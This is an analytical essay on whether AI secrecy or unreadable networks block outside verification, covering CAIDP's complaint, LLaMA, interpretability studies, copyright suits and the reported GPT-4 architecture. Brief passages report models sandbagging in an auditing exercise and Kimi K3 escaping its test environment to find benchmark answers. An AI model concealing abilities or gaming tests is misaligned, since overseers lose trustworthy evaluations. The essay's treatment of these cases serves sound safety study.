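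In the announcement on its case page, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP objected that these systems "produce results that cannot be replicated or proven", and in the next paragraph it objected to "the secrecy surrounding the products". The first page of CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), has a similar sentence: "The outputs cannot be proven or replicated."

That short sentence covers several problems. One is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the software often picks among likely next words at random. Another is that companies update their models without saying what has changed, as Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*. OpenAI could have dealt with both by letting testers fix the settings and the version. Proving that an answer is correct is a separate problem. A lawyer who wants to know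 whether GPT-4 has invented a court case would still have to look the case up, even if she had the training data and the weights.

The two complaints merged most clearly where CAIDP discussed transparency. It listed the details that OpenAI had withheld and then quoted two commentators in succession. The first, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and its politics, complained that researchers had no way to know what the models "are trained on". Without knowing how companies built them, she wrote, nobody could test them properly, predict harms or decide where not to use them. She wrote that the tools "are black boxed". People usually call a system a black box when they can't follow its workings, but Crawford meant that companies had withheld information about their tools. She wanted data and documentation, and she thought companies could reduce harm without releasing the whole model.

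The other was Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote "We don't know" about both how much data and how much compute went into GPT-4, with "we" meaning everyone outside OpenAI. He went on to write that neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", meaning the full range of things it could do. So, he wrote, "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses", this time using "we" to include OpenAI.

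Clark's meaning is clear enough in each place. But CAIDP presented his remarks and Crawford's as evidence of a single lack of transparency, and blamed OpenAI for it because the company had declined to publish details. OpenAI had no text that would have revealed what GPT-4 was capable of, but a reader could easily conclude that it had left such text out of the technical report.

The policy language that CAIDP relied on made it easier to merge the two complaints. The FTC had declared that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was none of these. CAIDP also cited the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement that hundreds of experts had endorsed. Under its "Right to Transparency", people affected by an AI decision should have access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". OpenAI could have described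 its techniques, but nobody had worked out the logic behind most of GPT-4's answers. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, worded its principle more carefully, asking developers for information "consistent with the state of art". CAIDP quoted it too, but didn't discuss what the state of the art allowed.

CAIDP also treated two different remedies as one. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training more powerful models, and its FAQ explained that people could go on using systems already on the market. CAIDP wanted the FTC to block further commercial releases of GPT-4. Yet it told the FTC that the letter's signatories wanted to suspend further deployment of models such as GPT-4, and that this was "precisely the focus of this Complaint".

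By July, newspapers were reporting that the FTC had opened an investigation. According to CAIDP's summary, the agency's demand letter asked OpenAI about consumer complaints, its use of personal data, the reviews it carried out while developing models, and the steps it took to filter and audit their output. A company can answer all of these questions from its records, and a regulator with legal powers can make it disclose the answers, at least to the regulator. If the FTC had also asked why GPT-4 gave a particular answer, OpenAI would often have been unable to say.

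Other writers that summer kept the two problems separate. Liao and Wortman Vaughan, both at Microsoft Research, listed "Massive and Opaque Architectures" and "Proprietary Technology" as different obstacles to transparency for language models. Under the first, they noted that no technique could give a complete picture of a model's knowledge or reasoning, and that even experts didn't fully understand how transformers work. Under the second, which they called an elephant in the room, they discussed companies withholding model weights and details about data and size, and they doubted that anything except regulation would change this behaviour. This was fairly blunt criticism from employees of a major investor in OpenAI.

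In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) separated secrecy from unreadability even more clearly. They were replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language and amount to a theory of it themselves. They objected that the leading models were corporate products, so other scientists couldn't replicate the results. They added that "even if the models were open-source", nobody understood how they worked, whereas a scientific theory has to explain something.

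Kodner and colleagues blamed secrecy for slightly too much. They wrote that nobody knew how much text GPT-4 could take in at once, because OpenAI wouldn't release the details. But OpenAI's price list, which CAIDP had copied into its complaint in March, offered a version that could handle 32,000 word fragments, about sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Secrecy did leave them guessing at GPT-4's size, which OpenAI could easily have disclosed. They extrapolated from earlier models and guessed that it had at least a hundred times as many weights as GPT-3, which would be 17.5 trillion or more.

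### The merged argument and two tests

CAIDP never wrote its reasoning out step by step. Something like this seems to lie behind it:

1. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify that GPT-4 is safe.
2. They can't verify it because they can't see inside it.
3. They can't see inside it because OpenAI keeps the details secret.
4. So if OpenAI published the details, outsiders could verify that GPT-4 is safe.

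The argument works only if the phrase "see inside" changes meaning partway through. If it means knowing how OpenAI built the model, line 3 is true, but line 2 gives at most part of the reason, because a person can know the architecture and the training data and still not know what the network will do with an unusual prompt. If it means following the computation, line 2 is much more plausible, but line 3 is false, because OpenAI's own engineers couldn't follow it either, and nobody was keeping anything secret from them.

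If OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4 in March 2023, including the weights, outsiders could have checked most of the facts that Schmidt, Falcon and Luccioni wanted, and done the fine-tuning that ARC wasn't able to do. They would then have known about as much as OpenAI did.

But OpenAI's engineers already had full access to their models and still didn't know everything the models could do. They had all of GPT-3's weights, code and data for months before anyone knew that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Outsiders given the training data would also have had trouble finding out what was in it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan say such datasets contain hundreds of billions of word fragments, or even more than a trillion. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 5,700 years to read a trillion fragments. A computer can search the text for a particular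 book far faster, but somebody has to decide what to search for.

Suppose instead that GPT-4 is secret but readable. OpenAI's engineers have worked out how it decides when to refuse and whether it ever tries to deceive, but they have not published the explanation. The institute's phrase "not even their creators" would be false. Schmidt would still not know what was in the training data, and Falcon would still be unable to reproduce the model. Outsiders would have to take OpenAI's word on whether GPT-4 was safe.

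Volkswagen's diesel cars were in roughly this position until 2015. The company had installed software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Its engineers could read that software, but regulators couldn't. Outsiders caught the deception by measuring emissions on the road, though anyone competent with access to the code could have found it sooner.

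GPT-4 wasn't readable, but if it had been, the merged argument would have been quite a good one. Only secrecy would have kept outsiders from explaining the model, and publication would have removed it. Most commercial software is like this, which may be why the argument seemed natural to people who had spent their careers demanding that companies open up their algorithms.

### Whether secrecy makes opacity worse

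A defender of the merged complaint can reasonably reply that secrecy can keep a network unreadable for longer, because networks become readable only when somebody works on reading them. Interpretability researchers work from weights and activations, and by keeping GPT-4's private, OpenAI decided who could try to read the model.

Restricted access limited research on the insides of language models to some extent. Google had published the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, and so many academics studied its insides that the work became known as BERTology. "There is no equivalent to BERTology for the latest crop of LLMs," Kodner and colleagues wrote in 2023, because researchers no longer had the access they'd had a few years earlier. Some researchers adapted. According to *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), models that people could reach only through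 a company's text interface required methods that worked without weights or gradients. Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight or input would alter the output. Without weights or gradients, researchers can study only a model's behaviour.

Kodner and colleagues compared AI companies to used-car dealers, who know more about the car than the buyer does and want to make the sale. If only OpenAI's employees can study GPT-4's internals, outsiders cannot check the employees' findings, even if those findings are correct.

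Secret training data can also make a network harder to understand. The three linguists mention networks that seemed to detect skin cancer from photographs. Researchers later found that the networks were relying on rulers and surgeons' ink marks, which appeared in the pictures of cancers. Someone looking through the training photographs may notice the rulers and test whether the network relies on them, which may never occur to someone who has only the weights.

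The reply is correct that secrecy slowed the work down. But this doesn't make the merged argument sound, because the reply concerns how soon people might learn to read a network, while CAIDP was complaining about a product already on sale. The reply also supports only some kinds of disclosure. Researchers trying to read GPT-4 would have needed its weights and enough of the architecture to run them. The training data would also have helped, but details of the training compute and hardware would have been of little use.

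Even with every parameter, as Kodner and colleagues acknowledged, it isn't straightforward to explain a model's behaviour, and it gets harder as models grow. Years of BERTology hadn't produced a complete account of BERT, which has at most 340 million weights. Outsiders could develop their methods on models whose weights they had, such as Meta's LLaMA, but without GPT-4's weights they couldn't test whether those methods worked on the most capable model of the day. OpenAI could have allowed some of this testing without publishing the weights, by letting approved researchers record activations on its computers.

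Nobody has measured how much faster the research would have gone if more people had had access to GPT-4's weights. In Aaronson's roundtable, Yudkowsky answered that progress is always possible and that what matters is whether people can make enough of it in time. Someone who shares his view of the danger could accept everything in the reply and still want training to stop.

The fact that nobody could read GPT-4 also made the case against secrecy stronger than its critics may have realised. If OpenAI had been able to read the model, a regulator could have asked for an explanation of it and worried less about the training data. Since nobody could, the data, the test results and the records of past failures were the best evidence available, and keeping them secret did more harm. Crawford's complaint makes good sense when read this way.

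## LLaMA, February 2023: full weights in outside hands

On 24 February 2023, less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy of the weights under a noncommercial licence, and Meta decided on applications case by case.

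Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand "how and why these large language models work", and that this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. If Meta was right, people who had LLaMA's weights should have come to understand it in ways that nobody outside OpenAI could understand GPT-4.

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. The link was a torrent, which lets users copy files from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak, reported that Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. But users were already running the models. One fitted the largest onto a single data-centre chip,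 and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-weight version working on a laptop.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious user who went looking. In his newsletter the following Monday, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that such models have "broadly unknown capabilities", so every additional one in circulation raised the odds that somebody would discover something dangerous. He soon made nearly the same complaint about GPT-4. Although anyone could download LLaMA's weights and OpenAI kept GPT-4's to itself, nobody had a full list of what either model could do.

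### Facts that outsiders could check

Meta also published many details of how it built the models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) sets out the architecture in a short table and a few paragraphs. The smallest model has 32 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, and represents each position in the text with 4,096 numbers.

The model's published dimensions are enough to check its size. Each attention layer has 4 × 4,096² weights and each MLP layer has about 8 × 4,096², so a block has about 201 million and 32 blocks have 6.44 billion. The tables that turn 32,000 word fragments into numbers and back add another 0.26 billion, for a total of 6.70 billion, which matches the 6.7 billion Meta reported. Anyone with the files can also count the weights directly, whereas Kodner and colleagues had to guess GPT-4's size.

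Meta's figures for training compute are harder to confirm. The company reported using 2,048 chips for the largest model, each processing about 380 word fragments a second. At that rate, 1.4 trillion fragments take just under 21 days, which matches the 21 days given in the paper. The figures are consistent with one another, but an outsider would need Meta's logs to find out whether they are true.

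The paper also has a table of data sources, the sort of information Schmidt wanted from OpenAI. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 67% of the training text, and C4, a ready-made selection from the same archive, made up 15%. Computer code, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5% each, and scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied the rest. Touvron and colleagues also described the filters. For the Common Crawl pages, they trained a classifier to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, and threw out pages that didn't qualify. Readers can use this description to consider what biases the filter might introduce.

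Unlike the developers of fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, Meta didn't release LLaMA's assembled training dataset. Outsiders could collect similar text from the same sources but couldn't search the exact text Meta used.

Meta had also written much less about risk than OpenAI had. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to explain the release (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that giving out the full model allowed research and testing that were harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. But they found few details about how Meta had tested LLaMA for misuse, and they asked whether it could publish something like the system card from OpenAI, which critics had attacked for secrecy three months earlier. Both complaints were fair, because a company can publish a model's weights without saying how it tested the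 model, or describe its tests without publishing the weights.

### How Alpaca compares prices

Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Alpaca became a popular subject for people who wanted to study the internals of a useful language model.

One such group, also at Stanford, studied how Alpaca follows a single instruction to say yes if an item costs between two given prices and no otherwise. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used random prices from $0.00 to $9.99. They kept the gap between the two limits between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. Within that range, Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

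The researchers described four ways a network might do this. It might check whether the price is above the lower limit, store the result as true or false, and check the upper limit when it answers. It might store a true-or-false value for each limit. It might find the midpoint between the limits and measure how far the price is from it. Or it might carry the two limits together as one item and make the comparison at the end. Each method always gives the right answer if followed correctly, so correct answers don't show which one Alpaca uses.

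To find out, Wu and colleagues swapped parts of the model's activations between two runs. Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55, so the correct answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. If Alpaca stores the result of the upper-limit check somewhere, copying that value from the $9.50 run into the $3.50 run should change the answer from yes to no. Copying the result of the lower-limit check should change nothing, since both prices are above $1.30. The researchers made many such swaps and counted how often Alpaca's answer matched each hypothesis's prediction.

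It is hard to know what to copy, because a block passes on 4,096 numbers for each position in the text and the network may spread a single true-or-false value across hundreds of them. So the researchers trained a program to rotate this 4,096-dimensional space, using a table of 16.8 million numbers, until the value lined up with a limited set of coordinates that they could swap. Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, also learns how many coordinates each value needs, which earlier versions had left to trial and error. In the successful cases, it needed 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

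The best swaps matched the prediction 86% of the time under the hypothesis that both limits are stored, and 90% under the hypothesis that only the lower limit is, though tracking two values at once is a harder test. The two rival hypotheses, the midpoint method and the combined-limits method, reached 70% and 72%. With random rotations instead of trained ones, the first two hypotheses would score about 50% and the rivals about 60%.

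A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers can find meaningless patterns, and Wu and colleagues checked for this after their reviewers raised concerns about the measure. They ran the search on a LLaMA-sized network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, and it still scored as high as 69%. That score fell to zero when they changed the details of the task. Alpaca's results held up under similar changes, which makes these checks more convincing than the 86% itself. A rotation trained on the limits $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well for $2.51 and $5.51, and the swaps matched 83% of the time both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

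This is good evidence about a tiny part of what Alpaca does, namely where it keeps the results of two comparisons while it answers one kind of question about prices under $10. It doesn't explain how Alpaca works out that 3.50 is more than 1.30, or most of its errors, which make up 15% of cases. The researchers looked at seven of the 32 blocks. They noted that they could test only the hypotheses they had thought of, and that failing to find a structure doesn't prove the network lacks it. Someone who wanted to know whether Alpaca ever misleads its users would first have to propose precisely how it might do so.

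### Pushing Alpaca towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard suspected that a model's activations can contain information about what is true even when its answers are false. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), they tested this on the smallest LLaMA with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which OpenAI had also used on GPT-4. They paired the questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and fed the pairs to the model.

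Each of this LLaMA's 32 attention layers contains 32 small units called heads, which work in parallel, for a total of 1,024. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. Many did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time on pairs not used in training.

To make use of this, they picked the heads whose classifiers had done best (48 in their preferred setting) and calculated each head's average activation for true answers and for false ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. As the model wrote an answer, they pushed each chosen head's activations a fixed distance in that direction for every new word fragment.

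The intervention raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1% on questions the researchers had not used to find the direction. This score, labeled truthfulness in the abstract, multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Alpaca's share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

The share of true answers from Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. The share of informative answers must therefore have fallen from about 93% to about 84%, so some of the gain in true answers came from Vicuna saying less.

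Other results in the paper make the gain look less remarkable. Versions of GPT-3 graded the answers, and a human check of LLaMA's answers found that the automatic grades slightly overstated their truthfulness. On two other sets of factual questions, the same push raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% and from 89.6% to 91.1%. Li and colleagues also compared methods on the plain LLaMA, using 5% of the questions to guide each one. The push raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting worked examples in the prompt, which anyone can do through a text box, raised it to 49.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

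The researchers' push changed Alpaca's behaviour, but they wrote that they "make no claims about mechanistically understanding" what it does inside the model. The direction they found may track truth in general, or something narrower, such as whether a statement sounds like the popular myths that make up most of TruthfulQA.

A modest version of Meta's prediction proved correct. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done either experiment on GPT-4, since both required reading and changing activations. Both groups worked at universities, which Meta had intended to supply with the weights anyway, so the leak probably made little difference to them. But the price study explained only one step in one task, and the truthfulness study found a useful direction whose meaning is uncertain, so together they cover a very small share of what a 7-billion-weight model does.

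### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

The data table led to a lawsuit. Under books, Touvron and colleagues named Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and Books3, which they called a publicly available dataset. Books3 was publicly available, but the books in it were pirated.

Because copies of Books3 were in circulation, authors could check whether their own books were in it. In July 2023 a group of them, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, sued Meta. Schmidt had said that writers had no such way to check GPT-4's training data, and LLaMA's case shows that he was right about the value of disclosure. One sentence in a technical paper was enough to connect a particular book with a particular model, without anyone having to understand the network.

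In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed all the authors' claims against Meta except the one for copying their books to train LLaMA, which Meta hadn't asked him to dismiss, according to *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that follows such cases. In June 2025 he ruled that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he considered the use highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive argument that it harmed the market for their books, and the record contained no evidence of such harm. They have since asked him for permission to appeal, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports.

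Related lawsuits have covered Meta's records in more detail than its paper did. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told the court it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge replied that this "seems rather fanciful to me". In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download two pirate libraries, LibGen and Anna's Archive. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, will start on 3 May 2027.

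The table of data sources in the LLaMA paper was Meta's own account, and readers could not tell whether it was complete, though it was accurate enough to lead to a lawsuit against the company. A court can find out whether such a list is complete because it can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

Meta said much less about training data in its next paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which described the data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". The paper gave the size, 2 trillion word fragments, and said that the data included nothing from Meta's own products and that Meta had used the most factual sources more heavily. It had no table of named sources like the one in the LLaMA paper.

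The lawsuit may not have caused this, since the authors sued in the same month that Llama 2 came out. But any company lawyer could see which sentence of the earlier paper had led to legal trouble. Voluntary disclosure is weak because the facts that outsiders most want to check are often the ones that could cost the developer money, and a developer can stop publishing such facts even if it has done so before.

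Meta remained open about other things. The Llama 2 paper gives the chip-hours for each model, 3.3 million in total, and estimates that training emitted 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Luccioni had complained that OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues noted that their estimate leaves out cooling and some other uses of power, but they showed how they calculated it.

### A chat model anyone could download

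A sceptic could object that LLaMA is the wrong comparison for GPT-4. It was a base model, so it had no alignment to verify. In an example from the senators' letter, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA's developers had never trained it to refuse, so writing the note didn't go against its training.

This objection was reasonable for about five months. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-Chat alongside the Llama 2 base models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta had tuned the chat models with human feedback to be helpful and safe, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4, and it let the public download them for research and commercial use. Outsiders now had the complete weights of a model that was supposed to behave in a particular way.

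Besides the weights, Meta itself had the training data, the records of every stage of tuning and the engineers who had done the work. If full access were enough to verify that a chat model is safe, Meta could have done so.

The Llama 2 paper tested the model's behaviour. People read the answers that Llama 2-Chat and its competitors gave to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke bad ones, and marked the answers that broke the safety guidelines. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the set of prompts was limited, that the guidelines and the raters were subjective, and that the standards probably favoured Meta's own models. They had tested only in English, and they wrote that testing "could not" cover all scenarios.

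Meta had complete access to Llama 2-Chat but was far from being able to read the network. It delayed a 34-billion-weight version because it hadn't had time to test it with enough hostile prompts. It also used GPT-4, whose workings it couldn't see at all, as an additional judge of which model's answers were safer and more helpful.

Publishing the weights made behavioural tests more useful for finding faults. With GPT-4, outsiders had to trust that OpenAI wasn't changing the model between tests. Someone who downloaded Llama 2-Chat in 2023 can run the same prompts through the same model years later, and others can repeat the test. They can also train the model further on tasks they choose, which OpenAI didn't allow ARC to do with GPT-4.

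Full weights don't amount to a reliable audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a December 2025 exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had the weights of five models, at least two of them based on a later Llama, and tried to tell which were concealing their abilities. The auditors classified at most two of the five correctly.

### Open weights in late 2026

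Open-weight models in 2023 were much weaker than GPT-4, which was another reason to doubt that they could stand in for it. On HumanEval, the programming test OpenAI had used for its forecasts, the largest Llama 2 base model solved 29.9% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. A method that worked on Llama 2 might have failed on a more capable model, and outsiders had no way to find out.

The gap is now far smaller. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and then posted the weights for anyone to download. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out programming tasks on their own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, and neither company publishes its model's weights. Researchers can now study the inside of a highly capable model without a developer's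 permission.

Moonshot did take one unusual precaution by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Its evidence that this helped comes from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, more than twice the 33.3% that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved. So the cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, while the rest of the training had raised it by 57.

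Outsiders can partly check this by running K3 and K3.1 Pro on their own hacking tests to see how much the newer model has improved. To confirm what the cuts achieved, they would also need the uncut version and Moonshot's test. They can't tell from the downloaded weights what the company left out of the training data. Moonshot could supply the uncut version, the test and a list of the omitted data, so it is keeping the same kind of secrets as OpenAI did in 2023, although it has published 2.8 trillion weights.

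A model may have skills that a test fails to bring out. This problem weakened ARC's result on GPT-4, and no document from Moonshot would remove it. A high score can also mislead. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of its closed test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Testers have to know how a model got its score to interpret it, and the developers' published cases for the safety of K3.1 Pro and Llama 2-Chat both rest on outputs.

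Size has become an obstacle as well. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA and 400 times as many as the model in the price and truthfulness studies. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of the laptop on which Willison ran a LLaMA model in 2023. Anyone may download it, but only people with access to a large cluster of chips can run the whole model and record what happens inside.

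## The July 2023 leak of GPT-4's reported architecture

In the summer of 2023, people outside OpenAI published several details that the company had left out of GPT-4's technical report. If their figures are right, outsiders learned much of the information at issue in the argument over secrecy.

The first account came from George Hotz, a programmer known as the first person to crack the iPhone. On 20 June he said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion weights in each part, or 1.76 trillion in total. He didn't name a source, saying only that he knew "some rough numbers". He said that secretive companies are usually "hiding something that's not that cool", and that anyone could get the same result by spending eight times the money.

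On 10 July, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer account, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). They credited "many sources" and put the details behind a paywall. Somebody soon posted the main figures on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) listed them: about 1.8 trillion weights in 120 layers, about 13 trillion word fragments of training data, and a training cost of about $63 million. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a summary by the software company Klu, adds that the training run used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

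### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer, every word fragment passes through all the weights of every MLP layer. In a mixture of experts, each of these layers contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each fragment, sends the fragment to the top scorers and combines their outputs. If it picks two experts and weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the layer passes on 0.7 times the first output plus 0.3 times the second. The other experts are not run on that fragment, so a developer can add weights without adding much arithmetic. The idea was nearly 30 years old, as The Decoder pointed out, and Google had already used it in a language model.

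According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion weights each and used two at a time. Those two experts and the attention layers, which every fragment goes through, would together put about 280 billion weights in use, less than a sixth of the total.

The word "expert" misled some people. VK's *The Truth Behind OpenAI's Silence On GPT-4* described each expert as a separate model fine-tuned for a particular field. Experts are usually parts of a single network that train together, and nobody assigns them subjects. Any specialisation they develop is as hard to read as the rest of the network. But Soumith Chintala of Meta, who co-founded the software library PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same" as Hotz and described experts trained on different data, which would be closer to VK's description.

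The two accounts also disagree about the number of experts. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters total 1.76 trillion, close to the 1.78 trillion total for the other account's 16 experts of 111 billion. Grouping the 16 experts in pairs gives eight of 222 billion, almost exactly Hotz's figures, so his account may be a garbled version of the other one.

### How well the figures have held up

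There is some reason to believe the leak's general description of GPT-4. Dylan Patel, one of the two SemiAnalysis authors, said in Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors* that he had written about the mixture of experts in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

Patel and Wong also argued from speed. To write each new fragment of text, the chips must read from memory every weight the model uses for it. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can together read about 27 terabytes a second, so at two bytes per weight they could read a trillion weights about 13 times a second. Patel and Wong wanted 33 fragments a second, enough for the fastest readers. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older, slower chips, so the model probably did not use a trillion weights for every fragment. This is a good argument, but speed depends on the number of weights used for each fragment,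 not the total, and an ordinary transformer with 300 billion weights would fit the same evidence.

Much of what people took for confirmation was repetition. VK described Hotz's account as "confirmed" based on Chintala's vague remark. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and AI Business' *The New York Times sues OpenAI, Microsoft* reported that the complaint "reveals that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters". As far as its filings show, the Times had no inside information on this. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) states the 1.76 trillion figure as fact, without a source. A few pages later it says that "experts suspect" 1.8 trillion, and cites The Decoder's article about the leak.

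Nvidia came closer to confirming the size. At its conference in March 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang presented figures for a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion weights, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that many people took this to be GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia may well have known the model's size. It could also have picked a figure that people in the industry had already read about.

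OpenAI has been vaguer. Its lawyers wrote in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a related lawsuit by authors, that the company's models have "up to trillions of parameters" and that training a useful one takes "hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words". These ranges include the leaked figures and many others.

GPT-4 is therefore probably a mixture of experts with well over a trillion weights. The exact number of experts, the 13 trillion fragments and the cost are less certain, because they all come from the same unnamed sources.

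The lawsuits have produced better evidence about the training data than the leak did. The leaked list named two collections of web pages, Common Crawl and RefinedWeb, and added speculation about Twitter, YouTube and textbooks. It didn't settle whether OpenAI had used pirated books, a question Sutskever had declined to answer in March 2023. In the 2026 brief, OpenAI stated that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had trained on material downloaded from the pirate library Library Genesis, but that the other five models in the case, including GPT-4, had not.

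That is a party's own account, but the other side has had some means of checking such accounts. In January 2025 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a GPT-4 training dataset to the authors suing it, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The public still can't check the accounts this way, and PPC Land (2026) describes the September 2026 filings as heavily redacted.

### Calculating the training compute

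The leaked figures are enough to estimate how much arithmetic the training took. Running one fragment through a network takes about two operations for each weight in use, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights in use × word fragments

For GPT-4 this gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. An ordinary transformer that used all 1.8 trillion weights for every fragment would have needed 1.4 × 10^26, more than six times as many. Someone who knew only the model's total size would have overestimated the compute by about that much.

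The hardware figures provide a second way to check the total of 2.2 × 10^25 operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so 25,000 of them could do at most 6.4 × 10^25 in 95 days. Reaching the reported total would have required about a third of their maximum speed, which is believable for such a large run. The figures are therefore consistent, either because their source was well informed or because the source took care to make them agree.

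Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate "low-precision". Its match with the leaked figure is probably not independent support, because Epoch calculated its estimate from the training hardware and duration, and OpenAI has published neither. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch article, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leak.

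Even a rough compute figure has several uses, most obviously estimating cost. The hardware figures imply about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million at a dollar an hour, close to the $63 million in the leak. That covers only the chips for the final run. When the hosts of Latent Space suggested $500 million for everything, including data, Patel called it "a fair enough number".

The chip-hours can also be used to guess at the emissions Luccioni had asked about. At the rate per chip-hour that Meta reported for Llama 2, also trained on A100 chips, GPT-4's training would have emitted roughly 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though OpenAI's electricity may have been cleaner or dirtier than Meta's.

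Compute can also be used to compare models whose developers publish very different details. By the same formula, the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of GPT-4's total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times GPT-4's total. The capacity of data centres can be measured in operations too. Lee calculated in December 2025 that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

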